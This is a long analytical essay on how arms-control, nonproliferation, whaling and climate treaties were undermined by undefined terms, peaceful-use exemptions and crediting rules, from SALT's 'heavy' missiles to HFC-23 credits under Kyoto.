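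The American lead in MIRVs was the main obstacle to limiting them. The reference article *SALT Treaties* blames a year's delay in opening the talks, from late 1968 to late 1969, during which the United States developed deployable MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. American officials also valued MIRVs as compensation for the Soviet lead in launchers. But the American lead was temporary, and the larger Soviet missiles could eventually carry more warheads than American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for President Nixon, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

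Verification was a more respectable reason to count launchers. Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States on the commission that handled SALT complaints, told a U.S. Senate committee in 1979 that American planners had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because satellites and other remote sensors could monitor launchers more easily. Satellites can count silos but can't see inside a missile's nose cone.

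SALT II worked around that problem with counting rules. Once a party had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. The same applied to launchers. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be for ICBMs. No existing type of ICBM could carry more warheads than it had carried in tests. If a missile in a test went through the motions of releasing a warhead without letting one go, that also counted as a release.

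These rules were much tighter than SALT I's, but they came after the weapons had been built. The Soviet total of 818 was two below the limit, so SALT II allowed nearly all the growth that SALT I had failed to prevent. In the post where he called a MIRV ban out of reach, Michael Krepon of Arms Control Wonk blames the Interim Agreement for the build-up but defends the treaty on missile defences, which removed one reason for building more warheads.

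### The "heavy" missile that SALT I left undefined

The United States worried particularly about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. Article II of the Interim Agreement therefore prohibits converting launchers "for light ICBMs" into launchers "for heavy ICBMs". The Americans wanted to define "heavy", but the Soviet delegation refused.

On 26 May 1972, the day of the signing, the American delegation put on record its own definition of a heavy ICBM as one with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service with either country. It assumed that the Soviet side would give this "due account". The largest light ICBM was the Soviet SS-11. Within a few years, the Soviet Union was putting a new missile, the SS-19, into SS-11 silos. The SS-19 was well above the American threshold for a heavy missile and could carry more than three times the SS-11's payload.

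Soviet designers had begun work on the SS-19 before SALT I was signed, which probably explains why Soviet diplomats would not accept a definition of a "heavy" missile. The Americans knew about this gap and signed anyway. If they had refused, the Soviets might have agreed to a definition, but Nixon was already in Moscow for the summit.

The American statement did not bind the Soviet Union because a treaty obligation rests on consent. Under the usual rules of interpretation, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a document from one party can help to fix a treaty's meaning only if the other parties have accepted it as related to the treaty. The Soviet Union had rejected a common definition.

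The rest of the negotiating record, in FAS's text, shows that both delegations understood the difference between one-sided statements and agreed ones. On the same day, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that a ban on "significantly" enlarging silos meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent in their dimensions. His counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this "corresponded to the Soviet understanding", and the two sides recorded it as a common understanding. Semenov had also made a one-sided statement claiming extra Soviet submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs. Smith rejected this statement, which would have bound the United States if one-sided statements were binding.

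Even the agreed figure on silos was open to argument, because a 15 per cent increase could apply to width alone or to both width and depth. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 per cent wider increases its volume by 32 per cent (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Making it 15 per cent deeper as well brings the increase to 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II later limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent, whatever the combination of width and depth.

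The United States complained about the SS-19 in the joint commission, and Graybeal ranked it among the four most important of the eight questions the Americans raised there. The Soviets answered that they had never agreed to the American definition, and the United States did not declare a violation. American critics thought this approach too narrow. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that insisting on legal defences can be self-defeating if negotiators ignore the politics around an agreement. That is a fair criticism of the decision to sign without an agreed definition, but the SS-19 still did not violate the agreement.

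SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, its payload) than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. The wording was close to the American definition of 1972, but the treaty identified the SS-19, the missile that had caused the dispute, as the heaviest light ICBM. This meant that a missile the Soviet Union had already been deploying for several years did not count as heavy.

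A second American statement, on mobile missiles, was slightly more successful. The United States dropped its demand that the Interim Agreement ban these missiles, but announced that it would consider their deployment "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet Union developed a mobile ICBM, the SS-16, but never openly deployed it, and SALT II banned it by name. The warning may have had some influence, though the missile also had technical problems.

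### Tanks beyond the Urals

On 19 November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals, and required them to get rid of most equipment above those numbers. Article III counted all such equipment "within the area of application", apart from a short list of exceptions.

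In the two years before the signing, the Soviet army moved well over 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals. This broke no rule, because the Soviet Union had not yet signed the treaty and the treaty did not cover the area east of the Urals. But Western governments had expected the Soviet Union to destroy much of this equipment, and the army could have brought it back by rail in a crisis.

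Moscow then left the equipment of several army divisions out of the figures it declared under the treaty, because it had reassigned them to the navy as coastal defence troops. It claimed the same exemption for its naval infantry. The argument had some basis, since the governments had agreed in 1989 to keep naval forces out of the talks. But Article III counts tanks anywhere in the treaty area, and its exceptions do not mention navies. All 21 other signatories, including Moscow's former allies, rejected the Soviet reading. Unlike the move east, which was a loophole, the naval claim looks more like an attempt to disguise a violation as one.

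The other governments could still withhold ratification, and the CFE treaty could not enter into force until every signatory had ratified it. President George H. W. Bush declined to send it to the Senate while the dispute lasted, and the remaining work on START I slowed. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted both treaties and Western economic help, and his generals had left him with a position that nobody else supported.

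The Soviet Union settled the dispute on 14 June 1991 with two formal statements in Vienna. In the first, which was legally binding, it promised to cut its other forces by as many tanks, guns and vehicles as its coastal defence troops and naval infantry held. This removed any gain from the exemption without requiring the Soviet Union to admit that its reading had been wrong. In the second, only a political commitment, it promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals by the end of 1995, and not to use the rest to build up a strategic reserve. The other signatories accepted both statements, and Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July.

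Like the American statement on heavy missiles, these were unilateral in form. They worked because the state that made them was the one that had to act, and because the others accepted them. Timing also mattered, since the Americans raised the SS-19 after SALT I was in force, when they had little left to bargain with. Even so, withholding ratification secured promises covering only 14,500 pieces, perhaps a quarter of the equipment that had gone east.

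### New START's bomber rule and Russia's new weapons

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, did count warheads. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not, according to the strategist Lawrence Freedman's *Whatever Happened to Arms Control?* (2025). For missiles, the parties counted the warheads on board, and inspectors could check samples. For bombers, they used a fixed rule: "One nuclear warhead shall be counted for each deployed heavy bomber."

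A B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles, but the rule counted each bomber as one weapon. Sixty fully loaded B-52s would therefore have carried 1,200 weapons and counted as 60. The rule had a practical basis, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, and a count of the weapons actually on board would usually have been zero. Bombers are also slow, which makes them less suited than missiles to a surprise attack.

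Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official who testified about the treaty in 2010, argues in a 2021 paper for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) that the rule allowed both sides to increase their warheads under a treaty meant to reduce them, and that Russia did so. Russia's first declaration, in 2011, was 1,537 warheads, already below the limit, so it had room to add warheads even without the bombers. Still, the rule was hardly a trick by either party, since both had bombers and knew what the figure left out, and anyone could read the rule in the treaty's text.

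New START limited ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, but in 2018 Putin announced several weapons that fit none of these definitions. They included Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Burevestnik, a ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia reported successful tests of both in October 2025. The treaty did cover two other weapons he presented, because Sarmat is an ICBM and Avangard is a glide vehicle carried on one, initially a version of the SS-19.

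The drafters expected new inventions but could not agree in advance to limit them. Article V lets a party that believes "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" raise the question in a joint commission. The other party must discuss it but does not have to accept any limit. Russia maintained that Poseidon and Burevestnik were outside the treaty, and it had a good case based on the wording. While the treaty lasted, Russia never had enough of either weapon to change the balance, so this gap probably did less harm than Russia's decision in 2023 to suspend inspections and data exchanges. Freedman wrote in 2025 that Russia was still keeping to the numerical limits.

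New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated a successor, but according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

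When New START expired, the United States and Russia may have had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of such a deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from that week. But when the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that there was no dialogue. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) describes the Kremlin spokesman's complaint in late September that talks should already have begun.

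No treaty now limits American or Russian strategic weapons. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries already have a formal dialogue like this with Britain and France, and that it has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010. As of December, negotiations on a replacement treaty had not begun.

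## What happened when treaties exempted peaceful or scientific uses?

The limits on warships and missiles applied regardless of how their owners meant to use them. Other agreements allow something for one use and forbid it for another, usually because the permitted use is valuable. Governments want reactors for research and electricity, and rockets for launching satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas that soldiers may not use in war.

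Such exemptions are hard to police because the same object or act can serve both permitted and prohibited uses. A reactor that runs on natural uranium produces plutonium whatever its owner's plans, and a large radar can either track satellites or help to direct missile defences, the issue in the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A government knows its own purpose, but outsiders, even with satellite photographs, have to infer it from what the government says and from the design and scale of what it does.

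### India's "peaceful" explosion of 1974

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium.

The Canadian agreement of April 1956, summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), allowed India to use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. That same year, India promised the United States that it would use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither supplier defined "peaceful" or mentioned explosions.

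Canada also had almost no way to check how India used the plutonium. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records a Canadian diplomat's account of a confidential letter to Prime Minister Nehru. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use the resulting plutonium only for peaceful purposes. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel. The reactor would also burn Indian fuel, and according to the letter, nobody could tell which plutonium came from which fuel.

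The American official who saw the letter replied that it meant "the Canadians had no safeguards". The diplomat privately agreed that the terms were bad, but explained that Canada had little basis for demanding inspections because the 1956 agreement had not included any. If Canada refused the deal, he said, India might finish the reactor alone with its own fuel, and a failure would then hurt Canada's reputation.

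The suppliers foresaw the problem. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified American documents, Canada was "unsettled" to find in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. A document summary from the Wilson Center (1972) notes that the State Department cautioned India in October 1970 that a "peaceful" nuclear explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would be incompatible with the American supply agreements. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi in a 1971 letter about the consequences of using Canadian materials for an explosive. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event.

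India argued that it could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. This was less far-fetched in 1974 than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both experimenting with nuclear explosions for engineering, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promised to share the benefits with other countries. The NPT also closed this gap for its non-nuclear members by forbidding them to make any nuclear explosive device, even for peaceful purposes. But India refused to join, and the supply agreements of 1956 still had the old wording.

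India had not been especially secretive, either. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reviewed India's past statements and found "no dissimulation". Gandhi had said openly the year before that India was studying nuclear explosives. Schneider also conceded that the Indians "do not agree with our interpretation of the agreement".

Whether India used a loophole or committed a violation depends on the purpose of its 1974 test. Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, writes that India "had broken no agreement with Ottawa". That is defensible if an engineering explosion counts as peaceful and if India really wanted the device for engineering. The second condition is doubtful, because Raja Ramanna, who had led the team that built the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. His admission came 23 years after the test,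 too late to help Canada. The suppliers' warnings didn't settle the matter either, because they were unilateral, like the American statement on "heavy" missiles in 1972, and came long after the suppliers had handed over the goods.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and ended it in 1976, after ministers opposed a draft deal to resume it. The main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, require a buyer to promise that it won't use the goods for any nuclear explosive device. The US Congress, angry about the heavy water, went further that year and required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities as a condition of American nuclear exports. The suppliers' group adopted a similar condition in 1992.

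These rules removed the ambiguity in "peaceful" for later sales, but CIRUS ran until 2010. The rules also depend on sellers' willingness to apply them. In 2008 the group exempted India from the condition on inspections, largely at the United States' urging. Canada has since resumed selling uranium to India. The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact* describes the most recent deal as part of a major expansion of civil nuclear cooperation.

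### North Korea's satellite launch

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced the Leap Day understanding. North Korea would suspend uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site, nuclear tests and long-range missile launches, and the United States would send 240,000 tons of food aid. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite.

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much the same engines, stages and guidance as a long-range missile. A satellite launch therefore provides experience with most of the technology a missile needs, but it does not test whether a warhead can survive re-entry.

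The two governments had issued separate statements, and New Paradigms Forum's *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day "Agreement"* found no sign of a common text. Both statements referred to a moratorium on "long-range missile launches", and neither mentioned satellites.

American officials insisted that they had covered the point orally. In *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*, published by the Council of American Ambassadors, one of the American negotiators writes that any launch, "including one characterized as a 'civilian' or satellite launch", was to be a deal breaker. An article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, supports this account. Three days before Kim Jong-il died in December 2011, its author met a North Korean official who claimed a "sovereign right" to launch satellites. The Obama administration had already heard similar statements and answered them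 with a strong warning.

So the Americans knew about the gap at least ten weeks before the announcement. Jeffrey Lewis, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2012), pointed to three missing words. In a joint communiqué in 2000, North Korea had promised not to launch long-range missiles "of any kind" while talks continued. Lewis thought the North Koreans had probably dropped the phrase on purpose this time, and he could not explain why the Americans had missed it. Hot Air's *North Korea's missile launch torpedoes Obama's engagement strategy* (2012) summarises his further suggestion that the negotiators may have treated North Korea's acknowledgement of the American position as agreement to it.

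The negotiators may also have preferred a warning to no deal, since a government that claimed a sovereign right to launch satellites would probably have refused to sign it away. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence that they had discussed satellites beforehand. If it is right, the SALT I talks on "heavy" missiles had gone the same way. The oral warning was even weaker than the written American statement of 1972, because the public could not check what each side had said.

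North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April, and it broke up soon afterwards. The United States cancelled the food aid and the understanding collapsed.

An earlier UN Security Council resolution was clearer. Adopted in 2009, it prohibited North Korea from conducting "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which plainly covers a satellite launcher. The April launch therefore violated the resolution, whatever the Leap Day statements meant. The Council then condemned the launch and said that calling it a satellite launch made no difference. The clear wording made it easier for China and Russia to join the criticism, but it did not stop North Korea, which put a satellite into orbit that December.

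### Japan's research whaling

The whaling convention of 1946 lets each government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. It also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they may sell the meat. The exemption mattered little while commercial whaling was legal. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and Japan ended its commercial hunt in the Antarctic in 1987. Later that year Japan began a research programme there, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 seasons. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005.

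Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 2010. It argued that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise and quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency telling a parliamentary committee that the hunt was needed for a stable supply of minke meat. Japan answered that the convention let each government decide whether to issue permits.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ took a route between these positions. It accepted that a government has some discretion, but held that the purpose of a permit "cannot depend simply on that state's perception", in the passage quoted in a commentary from Lancaster University (2014). The judges also declined to decide the case on what Japanese officials privately wanted. They asked two questions:

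1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. If it kills whales, are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The second question let a court examine a programme's purpose using documents. The court's press release, reposted as Scoop's *Whaling in the Antarctic*, lists the relevant evidence, including the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how the programme chose its sample sizes, its time frame and scientific output, and the gap between the planned and actual catch.

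The court found that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research. The programme did badly on the second question, partly because of its catch:

| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, give or take 10 per cent | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in a typical later season, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

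Japan had justified a minke target about twice that of the first programme by saying it needed to study how whale species competed for food. But it caught only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, which made competition hard to study. The shortfall had practical causes, including interference by protesters and a diplomatic request to spare humpbacks. Yet Japan had not revised the plan to fit the smaller catch, and it maintained that the research was still producing useful results. This suggested to the court that the original targets had been larger than the science required. Japan had also given little thought to non-lethal methods. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and the court considered its scientific output limited.

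The judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside the exemption, and they ordered Japan to revoke them. One of the four, Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf, argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* that reviewing a research plan was a job for the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. He also thought it inconsistent to call the programme scientific research and then find that the permits were not for research. His first objection is less persuasive because the committee can only advise, so Japan could have ignored it. The second has some merit, but the majority's distinction makes sense because a programme can do genuine research and still kill far more whales than the research needs.

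The judgment forced Japan to write a more careful plan, but it did not end whaling under the research exemption. Japan now knew from the court's test what a lawful programme would have to look like. It cancelled its Antarctic catch for one season and returned in late 2015 with a plan to catch 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, about 60 per cent below the old target. An expert panel of the whaling commission said Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales for the research. Japan went ahead and caught exactly 333 whales in each of four seasons, more than three times its catch in 2012–13. This removed the gap between plan and catch that had hurt its case in court.

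Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019, after the commission rejected its proposal to reopen commercial whaling. No longer needing the exemption, it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The NPT's non-nuclear members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards, to keep them from diverting nuclear material to bombs. But the treaty bans them only from having nuclear explosives, not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Inspectors would have trouble tracking the fuel on board, because a submarine's reactor is a military secret and the vessel may be at sea for months.

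Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, deals with this as follows:

1. The state tells the IAEA that it wants to use nuclear material in a permitted military activity. It confirms that this breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use and that it won't make explosives from the material.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material involved.
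3. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

Critics call this a loophole because a state could withdraw material for a submarine and then use it for a bomb. The danger is greatest with highly enriched uranium, which the American and British navies use, because one reactor core may contain enough for several weapons. Defenders reply that the drafters included the clause deliberately. The Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna says that the NPT's drafters "foresaw" naval propulsion, and they did, since some European governments were interested in nuclear ships at the time. The gap was known, like the exception for underground tests in 1963. Diverting the fuel to a weapon would plainly violate the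 NPT, and the exemption would help the violator mainly by making the diversion harder to detect.

For about fifty years the question was theoretical, because no state had completed an Article 14 arrangement. Australia now plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help under the AUKUS partnership. The three governments have agreed that Australia will receive no nuclear material for the submarines until it has an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. The partners reported in the Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (June 2026) that the talks were continuing and had reached details such as how to define the areas in which inspectors account for material. They say the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no nuclear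 material. China objects to the transfer and has repeatedly put it on the agenda of the IAEA's board.

Brazil is designing its own submarine and will make its own fuel, from low-enriched uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. The safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina has a similar clause, Article 13, which provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use. Brazil interprets this to mean that safeguards continue in a modified form. In a statement to the NPT review conference in May, Brazil (2026) reported regular consultations since 2022 and visits by senior inspectors to the relevant facilities, but no finished text.

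By early September 2026, South Korea had also formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November the agency said in its first report on the project that it was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation, and the South Korean news site Pressian (2026) quotes an official who expects technical talks to continue in 2027. On 18 November the agency's board discussed Australia, Brazil and South Korea under separate agenda items.

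### Who had to agree to each remedy?

The exporters could tighten their rules after 1974 without India's consent because they controlled goods that other countries wanted. This makes supply rules unusually practical, but they do little to restrain a state that already has the equipment or can build its own.

An explicit list is easier and clearer. Three more words in the Leap Day statements would have covered satellite launches, although North Korea would have had to accept them. The Security Council could impose its broader wording without North Korea's consent, but only while its permanent members agreed. The drafters of a list also have to anticipate the excuse. The exporters could name nuclear explosives in 1978 because India had tested one in 1974 and called it peaceful.

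The court's test can handle an excuse that nobody foresaw, because it compares a state's actions with its stated aims. It also requires the state, which has the relevant information, to explain its actions. But Australia could sue only because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In October 2015, shortly before its new Antarctic programme began, Japan excluded disputes about living marine resources from its general acceptance of that jurisdiction. The judgment had also come more than 26 years after the first research hunt began. A similar delay in a dispute over plutonium would be much more serious.

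With submarines, the parties are trying to settle the terms before the exempt use begins, while the IAEA and the suppliers still have some influence, which is an advantage over the Canadian agreement of 1956. The agency can negotiate over reporting and access, but Article 14 gives it no general power to reject a submarine programme because it distrusts the government. Australia and Brazil both have good safeguards records. Iran, which told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors, would be a much harder case, and it could ask for the same terms as earlier applicants.

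## How did environmental treaties come to reward or permit pollution?

Exemptions for research and peaceful uses let governments do things that a treaty would otherwise forbid. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a different weakness. It let chemical factories earn so much money by destroying a waste gas that some had reason to produce more of it. Other agreements, on the ozone layer and on sulphur from ships, permitted pollution that turned out to matter.

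### How factories earned credits for burning HFC-23

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that, under Kyoto accounting rules, counts as warming the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By the mid-2000s most producers in rich countries voluntarily captured and destroyed their HFC-23, while those in developing countries released it.

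The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only in industrialised countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. A company in Europe or Japan could buy the credit and emit an extra tonne, so total emissions rose if the credited reduction was not real.

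The credits were therefore only as good as the baseline, an estimate of what the factory would have emitted without the scheme. The rule for HFC-23, set out in the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, assumes that a factory would have released all of it unless local law required otherwise. The calculation goes like this:

1. Measure how much HFC-23 the plant destroyed in the year.
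2. Subtract any amount that local law required it to destroy.
3. Multiply the rest by 11,700.
4. Subtract the emissions caused by the destruction itself, such as those from fuel.

The board knew that a factory might make extra waste just to burn it for credits, so it barred new plants and set two limits on existing ones. A plant could claim credits only for the waste from as much HCFC-22 as it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used to calculate its credits (tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22) could not exceed its lowest rate in those years or 3 per cent, whichever was lower.

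DuPont, whose American plant had cut its waste rate to 1.3 per cent, urged the board to pay only for waste at that level. The companies behind the projects replied that their plants could not match that rate. The board had data from only two plants when it settled on 3 per cent, roughly the average in developing countries.

At that ceiling, one tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23, and 0.03 × 11,700 = 351. Each tonne of refrigerant therefore earned 351 credits. At €10 a credit, a common price in the scheme's early years, the sums looked like this:

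| Per tonne of HCFC-22 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income from credits | €3,510 |
| Income from selling the refrigerant (late 2005) | About €1,600 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | About €90 |

The waste was worth more than twice as much as the product. At this price, China's 65 per cent tax on credit income left its producers about €1,230 per tonne, but credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. India had no such tax. Credits brought in 63 per cent of the Indian company SRF's fluorochemical revenue in 2008 and 66 per cent in 2009, according to *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

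The nineteen plants that joined, most of them in China and India, made nearly all the HCFC-22 produced in developing countries in 2005. They expected about 82 million credits a year, worth about €820 million at €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost roughly $31 million a year. Governments also had a reason not to regulate, because a law requiring factories to destroy the gas would have ended the credits and, in China, the tax revenue.

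### Did factories make waste for the sake of the credits?

Plants could still exploit the two limits without breaking the rules. A plant could raise its output in 2000–2004 to get a higher production limit, produce up to that limit whether or not it had customers, and avoid improvements that would reduce its waste rate below the creditable level.

There are signs that plants raised their output early. Plants that reported several years of data increased output by about 50 per cent between 2002 and 2004, compared with the 33 per cent analysts had forecast for developing countries. Fourteen of the nineteen plants had their highest output at the end of the baseline period. But these figures are weak evidence, because demand for refrigerants was growing rapidly and some plants had just switched from making CFCs, the older refrigerants.

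The evidence on waste rates is better. CDM Watch, a campaign group in Bonn, reviewed 163 monitoring reports that the factories had filed. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) shows eleven plants running at or just above the highest rate that earned credits, although most plants' rates had varied far more before the scheme. Two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, used up their allowance early, and both produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant while it earned no credits. The Chinese plant's rate never fell below 1.64 per cent in 2002–2004, but it averaged 1.1 per cent over the five months without credits.

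A third plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit. It then cut back or shut down, and resumed normal production on 1 May, when its next crediting year began.

In response, a manager at Shandong Dongyue, a Chinese company whose output fell by 13 per cent after it reached its limit, attributed the drop to demand and maintenance, according to Eco-Business' *China denies breach of carbon credit rules cited in confidential documents*. China's environment ministry also cited maintenance, and said the plants had very little scope to reduce their waste rates. The World Bank, which had contracted to buy credits for about 130 million tonnes from two Chinese projects, called CDM Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic". It pointed out that China made far more HCFC-22 than the plants in the scheme did, and argued that credits therefore could not be driving demand. Szabo's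 *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reports both sides.

Maintenance is a reasonable explanation for the shutdowns, since every plant has to close at some point and a sensible manager would choose weeks when burning HFC-23 earns nothing. It does not explain as well why a plant would waste less raw material during such weeks. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* mentions that the rate of waste also depends on the catalyst and on how hard a plant is running, but the Chinese plant's output was in its usual range during the five months.

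The panel's own investigation had mixed results. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, from November 2010, accepts the allegations for particular plants but describes them as "not universal behavior". According to Eco-Business, the confidential full report compared sixteen plants before and after they reached their limits. Ten had lower waste rates afterwards, as expected if the allegations were true, and six had higher ones. If each plant's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would have lower rates almost one time in four, so the panel was right to call the result inconclusive. Two plants had even produced less than they could have claimed for.

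The scheme as a whole may not have issued too many credits. Carbon Pulse describes a study from RFF, an American research institute, which found that some plants had received far too many credits and others far too few, and that the two effects may have cancelled out. That would limit the harm to the climate, but the rule would be just as open to manipulation.

### What happened in Russia without the limits

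The Kyoto Protocol had a second crediting scheme, Joint Implementation, for projects in industrialised countries. Host governments could approve projects and issue credits themselves, and they issued 97 per cent of the scheme's credits this way, without international oversight. Four Russian plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more powerful greenhouse gas. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that limits on waste applied to three of the plants at first but were later removed, and never applied to the fourth.

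This was a much cleaner test than anything available in China. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, two carbon market researchers, compared the plants' waste with historical levels in Russia's national emissions records. In all four cases, waste jumped exactly when producing more of it began to earn more credits, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, not higher output. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one plant in Perm rose from 2 per cent of useful production to 16.9 per cent. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) gives their estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued while no limits applied.

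Kollmuss conceded in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the data could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon market specialist, rejected the findings. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for four such coincidences at once. Russian plants could profit by getting worse, rather than just by failing to improve, as Chinese plants could. This comparison also suggests that the CDM's limits, though loose, had prevented a good deal of abuse.

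### Who closed the gap?

The CDM's board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010. Its experts proposed lowering the ceiling on the waste rate from 3 per cent to 1.4 or 1 per cent, and basing the output limit on a plant's average past production instead of its best year. CDM Watch (2011) wanted a ceiling of 0.2 per cent. It argued that the plants had already recovered the cost of their equipment, and that even at 1 per cent the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant.

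The board also considered a ceiling of 1 per cent, or perhaps 1.2 per cent for plants that also burned waste from production lines outside the scheme, an idea that appears in the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001*. The version it adopted in 2011 cut the allowable credits by about two-thirds, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). But a registered plant could keep using the old method until its crediting period came up for renewal.

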